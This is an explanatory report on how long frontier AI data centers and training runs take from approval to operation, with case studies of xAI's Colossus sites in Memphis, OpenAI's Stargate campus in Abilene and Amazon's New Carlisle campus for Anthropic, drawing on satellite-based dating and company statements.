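# How long a frontier AI training project takes from approval to running, and what the delay means for AI races

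## The steps between approval and a running training job

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A handful of companies make such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). They train each model by using software to adjust the billions of numbers inside it until it predicts text or carries out tasks well. A training run is one continuous period of training on a cluster, a set of linked chips that work as a single machine. It may be pretraining, in which the model learns from large datasets, or reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scored attempts at tasks.

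The largest runs use a hundred thousand chips or more. A company that wants more chips in one place than any existing site holds must first secure money, land, electricity and permits, and then build. The time this takes limits how fast the company can respond to a rival and determines how long a government has to notice the project and act on it. This delay is usually called lead time, the time between a starting event and a finishing event. A lead time figure means little unless both events are specified.

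### What a project needs

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. Technicians mount them in servers, which they stack in racks a little over two meters tall. A common Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a data center that isn't used for AI, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research institute Epoch AI. Fans and air conditioning can't remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release the heat. Otherwise the building resembles a warehouse. Its electricity comes from the grid through a substation, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, and diesel generators provide backup power.

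A training run splits one calculation across all the chips, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so the cables and switches between them are a large expense. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, cites an expert who estimated that this network costs almost as much as the computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the manual for its database of AI data centers, uses a total cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion is for servers and network and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility works.

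A large campus takes a few thousand construction workers to build and far fewer people to run. Pilz and Heim estimate between one and five operating jobs per megawatt. The developer's own researchers write the training code and prepare the data. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text, which researchers can filter while the campus is being built.

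### Units

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a run. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed. Take 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and suppose that they reach 30% of that peak in practice. Over two months, or about 5.2 million seconds, they perform

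1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 5.2 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The example comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Training xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 300 times as many as in the example.

Capacity at sites with different chips can be compared in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100, which Epoch AI sets at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. (That is about twice the speed in the example above, because chips work faster on shorter numbers.) A sample entry in Epoch AI's database lists OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, with two buildings in operation, at a peak of 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's peak gives about 255,000 H100-equivalents for the two buildings, whatever chips they contain.

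IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so by Pilz and Heim's arithmetic one megawatt of IT power runs about 784 H100s, or somewhat fewer once storage and switches are included. The whole facility needs 20 to 50% more than its IT power. The Abilene entry lists 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 megawatts for the whole facility, and a site described as having "one gigawatt" could have that much of either. Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, since newer chips do more work for the same electricity. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known site, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt.

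### Three approvals

"Approval" can mean three decisions made by different people. Investment approval is when a company and its financiers commit money to a project. Public permission is any consent that a government body or regulated utility has to give, such as zoning, an air permit for the generators, or a grid connection. Run approval is the developer's internal decision to start or resume a particular training run.

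The last of these used to attract little attention, but it can delay a run even when money and permits are in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release. The company has also added safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had already kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold that summer while it tested its safeguards.

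The length of the delay depends on which approval it is counted from and, for investment approval, on what the money buys. Epoch AI estimates close to zero for renting chips, about half a year for buying them, and one to two years for constructing a data center, though xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. Epoch AI's estimates are rough judgments based on a few known projects and analysts' reports, and it acknowledges that the start and end of a lead time are hard to define. In principle, it counts from the planning of a new model to the model's deployment, which includes the training run and any work between training and deployment.

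The wait can be longer or shorter than that when measured from public permission. A company may apply for permits before it has the money, and a site needs several permissions that arrive at different times, so the wait can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured from the first or the last. Approval of the training run usually comes last. If the cluster already works, little remains except to launch the job.

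### The order of the steps

For a company that builds its own site, the sequence looks roughly like this:

1. Choose a site with spare grid capacity, fiber-optic lines within reach, some means of cooling, and little risk of floods or earthquakes.
2. Ask the utility for electricity and apply for building, water and air permits.
3. Secure the money; order the chips and the electrical equipment.
4. Clear the land and put up the building as far as the roof.
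5. Install the substation, generators and cooling equipment.
6. Fit out the interior with racks, cables and switches.
7. Switch on the power and test the cluster.
8. Approve the run and start it.

Much of this work can overlap. Step 2 can begin before step 3, and the chips can be in production during construction. A campus with several buildings can open in phases, with the first building running while crews still work on the others. Pilz and Heim describe this as common in the industry because it brings in revenue earlier. However, Epoch AI points out that a company may want to learn from its first buildings before it commits to later ones, in which case it builds the phases one after another.

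Other steps have a fixed order. Racks cannot be installed until the building has a roof, and a cluster cannot run without power and cooling. The time to power, which is the wait between requesting electricity at a site and receiving it, can be longer than construction. Some companies run on gas turbines at first and connect to the grid later. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the review of a power line restarted after ten months. Pilz and Heim say that prefabricated parts, experienced contractors, fewer backup systems and existing power lines nearby all save construction time, though these may not make the first training job start sooner.

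### The critical path

The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets a project's total duration. In a hypothetical project with four steps, investment approval comes at month 0, and the first three steps begin immediately.

| Step | Duration | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection (7 months of review, 9 of building the line) | 16 months | month 16 |
| Construction of the building | 10 months | month 10 |
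| Ordering and delivery of chips | 6 months | month 6 |
| Installation and testing, once all the others are complete | 2 months | month 18 |

The job can start at month 18. If the company pays for extra shifts and finishes the building in four months instead of ten, the job still starts at month 18, because the building stands empty until the power arrives. The company has spent money early on a building it cannot use yet.

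Cutting four months from the grid connection, by contrast, brings the start forward to month 14. If on-site turbines deliver power at month 5, eleven months sooner than the grid, the building becomes the slowest step and the job starts at month 12, only six months earlier than it would have with the original grid connection. A record time for one step is therefore little guide to the length of the whole project until the other steps have dates too.

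Run approval works the same way. If the developer reviews its safeguards during installation, the review adds no delay, but if the review begins at month 18 and takes a month, the job starts at month 19.

The toy project's time from approval to running also depends on which approval starts the count. It takes 18 months from investment approval, 11 months from the power line's regulatory consent, which comes at month 7, and perhaps a day from run approval.

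### How outsiders date the steps

Companies rarely publish a full calendar of this kind, so outsiders reconstruct one. The fullest public attempt is probably Epoch AI's, which combines satellite images, permit files and company statements. (SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has a comparable model but sells it to clients.) For each large American campus that it follows in this way, Epoch looks for three milestones:

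- Construction start: the first visible land clearing or building work, in images or in local permits.
- First operation: the first sign of a live electrical load. Epoch infers it from official documents, or from images of a finished building with cooling and power equipment beside it.
- 1 GW: the earliest date at which the whole campus has one gigawatt of total facility power. With Epoch AI's usual allowances for overhead, that corresponds to roughly 700 to 830 megawatts of IT power, and the campus may still be far from complete.

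The start of construction is the easiest step to see, because cleared land shows up well in low-resolution satellite images, which are available about every three days, clouds permitting. Sharper images are available only sporadically, but they matter for the later stages. At 30 centimeters per pixel, an analyst can count the fans on a cooling unit.

It is harder to date when a building starts operating, because the roof hides the racks and cables. Epoch AI assumes by default that this happens 150 days after the roof is complete, to allow time for installing the interior, racks and network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch postpones the date until the equipment appears. This rule detects slow sites better than fast ones, since a company that fitted out a building in 90 days without telling anyone would still be assigned 150 days. The resulting dates also can't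 be used as evidence that fit-out takes five months, because some of them assume that it does.

Permits are also an imperfect source, because each one is a snapshot and plans change after the filing. When permits first put a site above one gigawatt, the true figure may already be 1.2 or 1.5. Some local governments also publish far more than others. Company statements are ambiguous too, since some firms call a site "operational" when it first draws power and others when the computing clusters come online.

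When no document gives a data center's power capacity, Epoch AI estimates it from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. Epoch multiplies the capacity of one cooling unit by the number of units, then divides by a small overhead factor to get IT power. At a Google site in Omaha, the estimate from seven cooling towers was 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. But according to manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity of such equipment can be twice or half the estimate, depending on how it runs. Epoch also once wrongly estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook one type of cooler for another. Where another figure was available for comparison, the estimates have been between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

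If Epoch's estimate of a campus's power is wrong, so is the estimated date when the campus reaches a given size. Suppose a campus grows by 100 megawatts a month and Epoch's estimate has just reached 1,000. If the true figure is 1.4 times lower, about 714, the campus will reach 1,000 megawatts nearly three months later than Epoch estimated.

Some of the dates are also forecasts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from construction start to one gigawatt, when no AI data center had yet reached that size. The database has grown since then, but by Epoch AI's December 2026 estimate it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30 to 79%), and most of its sites are in the United States. The published method also does not explain in detail how to read the images, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale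 AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out, so other researchers would struggle to repeat the work exactly.

The larger gap in the satellite data is at the start and end of a project. Investment approval normally comes before construction and doesn't show up in satellite images. First operation means that a building has power and probably working chips, but those chips may be training a model, running small experiments or answering users' questions. These uses look the same from above, so the date of the first training job has to come from the company.

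## Colossus in Memphis: a cluster in 122 days

The best-known fast project is Colossus, which xAI built in 2024 in a disused Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, a year after Elon Musk founded the company. Colossus opened in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100 chips. It had twice as many chips by February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, the model it had trained there. xAI says construction took 122 days. That figure is probably accurate, but it covers less than half of the time between the first work on the site and the release of Grok 3. xAI saved time by running gas turbines before it had air permits for them.

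### Building instead of renting

xAI first tried to rent. It already used about 16,000 Nvidia chips belonging to the cloud provider Oracle, and in 2024 the two companies discussed a further deal worth $10 billion over several years. The talks failed because of xAI's timetable and because Oracle doubted that xAI's preferred location had enough electricity, as DataCenter Dynamics reported. Musk explained on X that xAI had to be faster than any other AI company and therefore needed "our own hands on the steering wheel", a remark that McKay, in *Musk’s xAI Calls off $10 Billion Oracle Server Deal*, quotes.

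Renting is quick only when the chips are already running somewhere. In August 2024, the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's records was a Google site with the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s. Oracle would almost certainly have had to build a new cluster for xAI, so xAI was choosing between Oracle's construction schedule and its own.

xAI chose a factory in Memphis for the cluster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated history of the site, puts the start of construction at April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared there. By June, Dell and Super Micro were set to supply the servers. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2024) expected Grok 3 to need 100,000 H100s and thought the order might be worth $3 billion if the cluster was for that model. Epoch estimates that the building had 25,000 H100-equivalents in operation on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2, with 139 megawatts of IT power and a capital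 cost of $5.3 billion.

### What the 122 days include

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives 122 days as the time it took to bring the first cluster online in "the shell of an existing factory". NVIDIA (2024) used the same number for the building work and the supercomputer together. Neither company said what event starts the count. Counting back 122 days from September 2 gives May 3, nine days after the road appeared, so the count probably starts when work on the building began. The project took 131 days from Epoch's own start date.

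The count therefore includes refitting the factory and installing and connecting the machines. It leaves out the factory's original construction, the Oracle talks, the search for a site, the fundraising and probably the order for the chips, which Nvidia may have been producing during the refit. SpaceX compares its 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center, but that benchmark is for building on empty land.

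NVIDIA also reports that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. If Epoch is right that 25,000 H100-equivalents were running on August 11, the first rack had arrived by then and training began by August 30, before the cluster reached its full size. In that case, the 19 days are the time it took to start a job on part of the cluster. When the hall is finished and the racks arrive ready to install, a job can start within three weeks of the first delivery.

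### From the cluster to Grok 3

On October 28, 2024, NVIDIA announced that Colossus was training xAI's Grok models and that xAI was doubling the cluster's size. Musk announced in early January 2025 that Grok 3's pretraining was complete, and xAI released the model on February 17. If pretraining started around the time the cluster opened, it lasted about four months, and the remaining training and release preparation took another six weeks.

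The project took 299 days from the road on April 24 to the release on February 17, and the 122 days of construction were about two fifths of that. A rival that built its cluster as fast as xAI and took as long to train its model would still have released it about ten months after starting construction.

The doubling is harder to date. Epoch AI places it on February 17, the day of the Grok 3 release, because xAI reported that day that it was running jobs on more than 150,000 chips. The extra chips could already have been running for some time. *SpaceX* (Heffernan, 2026), an article on an investment site, repeats the company's claim that the second 100,000 chips took 92 days. Counting back 92 days from Epoch's date gives a start in mid-November, about three weeks after NVIDIA had described the doubling as in progress. Either the chips came online before February 17, or the company started counting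 after work had begun.

### Gas turbines before grid power

Access to electricity would normally have determined how soon the cluster could run. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of the power supply at both Memphis sites, reports that utilities gave Musk's team timelines that implied a wait of years for the first cluster. xAI instead brought in mobile gas generators, the first of which arrived in June 2024, so the first training job did not have to wait for a grid connection.

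By May 2025 the site was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid, and xAI had asked for another 150. Epoch estimates that the site's IT power was already 278 megawatts in February. If all the chips were running at full load, on-site generators had to supply nearly half of their electricity, not counting the power for cooling. The last substation looked complete and connected in a satellite image from February 2026, about 17 months after the first cluster opened. Without turbines, xAI would have waited roughly that long for a full supply from the grid, although it might have pressed for the substations sooner.

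The air permits also came after the machines, in July 2025, ten months after the cluster opened. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, commissioned aerial and thermal images that showed at least 35 turbines at the site, most of them running. In June 2025 it gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. BOOM's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits* reports that a flight over the site on June 15 showed 26 turbines still there, despite claims that xAI was removing half of them. xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment, which it interpreted as letting the turbines run for up to a year without a permit. It eventually removed 20 turbines and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

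### Colossus 2

In March 2025 xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet elsewhere in Memphis for a second, much larger site. In July it bought a former Duke Energy power plant a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators let it run turbines for a year without a permit. Power lines carry the turbines' electricity to the chips in Tennessee. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* links the move into Mississippi to growing opposition to gas generation in Memphis.

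Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to February 28, 2025. It lists 278,000 H100-equivalents in operation on October 19, twice that on April 6, 2026, and about 1.11 million on June 15. The site reached eleven times the size of the first Colossus cluster fifteen and a half months after land clearing began.

SpaceX's own figures for the second site are even shorter than 122 days. They look different beside Epoch's dates.

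| Cluster | Company's figure | Interval between Epoch AI's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips | 122 days | 131 days from the first site work |
| Colossus 1, second 100,000 chips | 92 days | 168 days from the first cluster, at most |
| Colossus 2, first 110,000 chips | 91 days | 233 days from land clearing |
| Colossus 2, second 110,000 chips | 64 days | 169 days from the first cluster, at most |

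The two counts agree only in the first row. A 91-day count that ended on October 19 would have begun on July 20, almost five months after the land clearing, so it probably covers only the later work, such as installing the equipment. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) dates the opening to January 2026, which would widen the gap between the counts. The drop from 122 days to 91 is therefore weak evidence that xAI got faster. Counted from the first visible work, the opening cluster at the second site took about 100 days longer than the one at the first, though it had nearly three times the computing capacity. The intervals for the later clusters are upper limits, because a satellite image shows only that equipment was in place by the date it was taken.

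### One gigawatt in twelve months

Epoch AI projected early on that Colossus 2 would reach one gigawatt within twelve months, faster than any other site (Quartz, 2026). Twelve months from the land clearing was February 2026. Musk announced in January that the site was running at one gigawatt and would reach 1.5 by April, according to Infobae's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026). But satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), and Epoch estimates 239 megawatts of IT power for that month.

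The projection was for the power of the whole facility, which is usually 20 to 50% higher than the IT power because of cooling and other overheads. Epoch's April estimate of 490 megawatts of IT power therefore corresponds to 590 to 735 megawatts for the facility, and its June estimate of 946 megawatts corresponds to 1,135 to 1,420 megawatts. This means Colossus 2 passed one gigawatt between April 6 and June 15, 2026, thirteen to fifteen and a half months after the land clearing and one to three and a half months later than projected.

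Other gigawatt figures for the site measure different things. SpaceX reported a "nameplate compute draw" of 1.0 gigawatt on March 31, 2026, but that figure covers both Colossus sites and counts every installed chip at its rated power, whether or not it was running. Cleanview's figure of 1.3 gigawatts for May 2026 is the generating capacity of the turbines in Southaven.

Epoch's pages also give two values for IT power alone. The Colossus 2 page, updated on August 12, 2026, gives 946 megawatts, while the overview of the largest sites gives 1,246. The lower figure is better supported for mid-2026, because Epoch calculated it from the chip clusters in SpaceX's prospectus and checked it against the cooling and generating equipment. The higher figure may be for a later date. In September 2026, Musk, quoted by Heffernan, put the number of chips at Colossus 2 at 550,000, compared with the 440,000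 used in the June estimate, and expected another 220,000 to be fully operational within about a week. Those numbers make growth of 300 megawatts by the end of the year plausible, but they come from the site's owner.

### The dispute over the Southaven turbines

When xAI set up the Southaven turbines in 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the company it needed no air permits because the machines sat on trailers and were temporary. The exemption lasted twelve months. The department later extended it by five months for some of the turbines because the permanent ones were late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* notes that the federal Environmental Protection Agency had taken the opposite view of such turbines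 in January 2026.

The NAACP sued in April 2026, when it knew of at least 27 turbines totaling 495 megawatts. By mid-May satellite images showed 59, and the case now covers 69. The plaintiffs asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The company also argued that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, that the plaintiffs had no standing, and that the Constitution does not allow private citizens to bring such suits. The Justice Department supported xAI, citing national security.

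On October 19, Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's motion to dismiss the case, and on October 30 she rejected xAI's. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, as The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports. The case continues, and at the time of that ruling she had not decided whether to order a shutdown.

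By then Colossus 2 had been running for a year. In March 2026 the state had also issued an air permit for 41 permanent turbines totaling 1.2 gigawatts, and it upheld the permit in November. SpaceX agreed to remove the 69 temporary turbines by mid-2027. Around the end of November the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, connected the site to its grid. Skidmore reports that Musk says the connection will supply almost a gigawatt, but that the TVA hasn't confirmed this figure. Even if the plaintiffs win, a shutdown order can no longer undo most of the time the turbines saved.

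Fines have so far been small compared with the value of that time. In a separate matter, the Mississippi regulator sought penalties of about $6.1 million for construction that began at three sites before the stormwater permit covered it. Anthropic, which now rents capacity at both Colossus sites, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, so the penalties equal less than four hours of its rent.

### Whether others could copy it

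Any developer with enough money can copy parts of the method, such as looking for an empty factory or warehouse, renting generators while the utility builds a substation, and installing racks in one hall while crews fit out the next. Construction may also have been cheap. In an early draft of its prospectus, SpaceX put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX deleted the figure from later versions. Power equipment adds to the cost, and in April 2026 the company agreed to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion.

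The chips cost far more. Epoch estimates the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion by June 2026. When the first cluster was nearly ready in September 2025, xAI had not yet raised the money for all the chips that Nvidia had set aside for the site, Bisnow reported. A company whose board or lenders want the full sum in place before construction would have to start building later. xAI's investors also had to tolerate losses. The AI business that SpaceX acquired, which includes the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

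Some of the conditions in Memphis are harder to find elsewhere. The warehouse for Colossus 2 was only two years old, and a former power plant with high-voltage lines was for sale just across the border in Mississippi, where the state regulator did not require permits for the first year. After Judge Brown's ruling, another developer could hardly count on the same exemption there. Turbines are scarce too. According to Cleanview, xAI's projects take up about two thirds of the order book of Solaris, its main rental supplier, and new machines can take years to arrive. If several developers had tried to copy xAI at the same time, most would have found no turbines to rent.

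The method still worked at about ten times the size, though the exact multiple depends on the unit. Colossus 2 has 1.11 million H100-equivalents, eleven times the capacity of the first Colossus cluster, but much of that increase comes from newer chips. It has 4.4 times as many chips and about 7 times the IT power, and the time from the first site work was 3.6 times as long. xAI limited the increase in time by adding capacity in blocks of 110,000 to 220,000 chips that could each start work before the rest were ready. Computing capacity at Colossus 2 grew about three times as fast per day as at the first site.

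Faster construction hasn't so far led to faster model releases. Grok 3 came out five and a half months after the first cluster opened. Colossus 2 began operating in October 2025, and Grok 5 was still being trained there when SpaceX filed its prospectus about eight months later.

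## Abilene and New Carlisle: large campuses that open in phases

Unlike xAI in Memphis, most developers of large AI campuses start on open land. OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, and the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, are two of the best-documented examples, and each opened a few buildings at a time. At both, the first buildings were running about 16 months after crews started clearing land. But lead times for these two sites range from seven months to more than two years, depending on which events mark the start and end.

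### Abilene, building by building

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build AI data centers. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, puts up the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which gives the evidence for each one. The date of the first racks comes from Crusoe (2025), and the date of the first jobs comes from OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025).

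| Event | Date | Months from land clearing | H100-equivalents running | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing for Buildings 1 and 2 | May 31, 2024 | 0 | 0 | Inferred by Epoch; Crusoe gives June 2024 |
| First racks arrive | June 2025 | 12 to 13 | | Stated by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI |
| First training jobs | shortly before July 22, 2025 | under 14 | | Stated by OpenAI |
| Building 1 | around September 26, 2025 | 16 | 127,000 | Inferred by Epoch, partly from a Crusoe announcement |
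| Building 2 | December 24, 2025 | 19 | 255,000 | Inferred by Epoch from a state filing and images |
| Buildings 3 and 4 | around May 23, 2026 | 24 | 509,000 | Inferred by Epoch |
| Buildings 5 and 6 | by September 10, 2026 | 27 | 764,000 | Stated by Oracle |
| Buildings 7 and 8 | November 1, 2026 | 29 | 1,019,000 | Estimated by Epoch |

Crusoe announced on September 30, 2025, that the first phase, Buildings 1 and 2, was live. Epoch counted only Building 1 as live, because a satellite image from four days earlier showed trucks and construction equipment still around Building 2. Crusoe also said it had "energized" both buildings within a year of starting construction. That would be about six months before Building 2 began operating by Epoch's account, but a building can have electricity long before it has all its chips.

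Epoch AI has already revised its date for Buildings 3 and 4 once. In April 2026, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings in operation. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were running at Abilene, the capacity of only two buildings, and Epoch changed its estimate to late May.

Even that may be slightly early. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Oracle telling investors on September 10 that it had delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in its latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. Oracle therefore delivered about 69,000 in the earlier quarter, which ran from March to May. The two quarters total about 200,000, enough to fill four buildings at Crusoe's figure of 50,000 each. If Oracle and Epoch mean the same thing by a finished building, Buildings 3 and 4 were still about 31,000 GPUs short at the end of May.

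The estimate for the last two buildings is the weakest. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch estimated that it would take the same seven months to finish. That figure assumed Building 3 opened in April, and the revised date in May moves the estimate for Building 8 to mid-November. The last two buildings may have been quicker, though, because Building 6 still had no chillers in late March and Oracle counted it as delivered less than six months later. Either way, the campus was late, since Oracle (2025) had projected all eight buildings by mid-2026.

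### Sixteen months and twenty-nine months

Building 1 was fully operational 483 days (about 16 months) after land clearing began. The whole campus took an estimated 884 days (about 29 months).

The shorter figure is the better estimate of how soon a developer can start serious work at a new site, because Building 1 alone had more computing capacity than the first Colossus cluster in Memphis. A developer that wants a million H100-equivalents in one place, for a run that would be impractical on fewer, should expect a wait closer to the longer figure.

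The eight buildings took 29 months partly because construction started in two phases. Crusoe and two investment firms started the last six in March 2025, nine months after the first two, according to Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI campus in Abilene moves to phase two*, so those six took about 20 months. If the partners had committed to all eight in June 2024, and had found the workers, equipment and electricity, they might have finished in early 2026.

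Electricity is the doubtful item on that list. A 200-megawatt substation had stood at the site since 2022, two years before the land clearing. According to Epoch AI, an expansion in 2024 let it supply both of the first buildings. The other six buildings needed much more power, and a new one-gigawatt substation was still unfinished in January 2026. Crusoe was also building a gas power plant on the site, with five turbines in place by September 2025 and five more under construction. The 16 months apply to a site that already had enough grid equipment for its first phase. Without the substation, Building 1 might have had to wait for the turbines.

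### Training on part of a campus

A training job needs only one finished hall. The first racks arrived at Abilene in June 2025, and on July 22 OpenAI reported that it had recently begun early training there, at most about seven weeks after the racks arrived. Building 1 wasn't full for another two months, and the last buildings were more than a year away.

OpenAI went on to train its main models on the unfinished campus, though early jobs like these may have been small tests. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* confirms that the company trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. NVIDIA reports that it and OpenAI set up the first cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs, which completed several large training runs. NVIDIA doesn't name the site, but the number of GPUs matches Buildings 1 and 2. On March 12, 2026, when only those two buildings were operating, OpenAI's chief executive,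 Sam Altman, said the company was training "right now on the first site in Abilene" what he thought would be the best model in the world, according to *GPT-6*, an online log of news about OpenAI's models.

GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, was OpenAI's largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That is slightly more than two buildings can hold at 50,000 GPUs each, so the run probably couldn't have reached its full size before March 2026, when Oracle started delivering chips for the third building. Astra still came out about two months before the campus was estimated to be complete, and it used little more than a quarter of the 400,000 GPUs that the eight buildings can hold.

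Some work never needs a whole campus. Small experiments fit in a few racks, and so does a copy of a finished model that answers users' questions. A company can spread thousands of these copies across whichever buildings it chooses. Reinforcement learning is also fairly easy to divide, because many copies of the model can attempt tasks separately and send back only their results. Pretraining is harder to divide because all the chips work on one calculation.

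How much of a campus a pretraining run needs depends on the size of the run. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If Buildings 1 and 2 worked on nothing else, at 30% of their peak speed, the same amount of training would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (255,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 6.5 million seconds, or 76 days.

The whole campus could finish the training run in 19 days, but few developers would wait ten extra months for the remaining buildings to save 57 days. A run ten times as large would take two years on two buildings and about six months on all eight, so it is practical only with the rest of the campus.

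Such a run also depends on the network between the buildings. Crusoe designed the campus so that hundreds of thousands of GPUs can share one network, and Oracle (2025) describes the equipment that connects them in a press release on its Zettascale10 system. Zettascale10 can also link several data centers into one cluster. If such a cluster works well for pretraining, a developer could combine finished buildings at different sites, and the completion date of any single campus would matter less.

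Opening Abilene in phases helped OpenAI considerably, even without a training run that used the whole campus. By Epoch's dates, the chips already installed there could do about 145 million H100-equivalent-days of work before November 1, 2026, where one H100-equivalent-day is the work one H100 can do in a day. The complete campus would need 143 days to do the same amount. A rival that opened an identical campus all at once on November 1 would reach that total in late March 2027, when OpenAI would have done twice as much work as the rival. This assumes that OpenAI kept every chip busy from the day its building opened, so the real advantage was probably somewhat smaller.

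### Seven months or sixteen at New Carlisle

Amazon's New Carlisle campus, on former farmland, is part of Project Rainier, a group of linked data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic and filled with its own Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing, in the northern section, to February 9, 2024, and lists Buildings 1 to 7 as operating on June 23, 2025. Those buildings had 300,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity and 398 megawatts of IT power, about three times the IT power of the first Colossus cluster.

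DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives a much shorter figure, reporting that construction started in September 2024 and that seven buildings were "up and running" within seven months. Cleanview's *Eight New Gas Plants Will Power Amazon's Next Wave of Data Centers* gives 18 months, measured from the spring of 2024 to when Amazon declared the first buildings operational.

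| Starting event | Finishing event | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Northern land clearing, February 9, 2024 | Buildings 1 to 7 operating, June 23, 2025 | 16 months |
| Southern land clearing, June 10, 2024 | Buildings 1 to 7 operating, June 23, 2025 | 12 months |
| Start of construction, spring 2024 | Amazon's public declaration, October 2025 | 18 months |
| Start of construction, September 2024 | Seven buildings "up and running", about April 2025 | 7 months |

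The four figures describe the same buildings. Epoch's figure of 16 months is about nine months longer than the seven-month figure, mostly because Epoch counts from the first land clearing, about seven months before the shorter count starts in September 2024. The other two months or so arise because DataCenterNews puts the start of operation in about April 2025 and Epoch puts it in June.

A lot of construction must have happened before September. Epoch expects Buildings 19 to 32 to take 22 months from their first foundations, because the first 16 buildings took that long from a similar stage. Those 16 were complete in March 2026, so their early foundations date from about May 2024. The roofs of all seven buildings were also finished by January 2025, and it's hard to see how crews could have roofed seven buildings of more than 200,000 square feet each within five months of breaking ground.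 September may be when the steel frames started to go up, or when Amazon's own project schedule began. If so, seven months is a reasonable figure for putting up and equipping buildings on prepared ground, but too short for a project that still has to prepare the ground.

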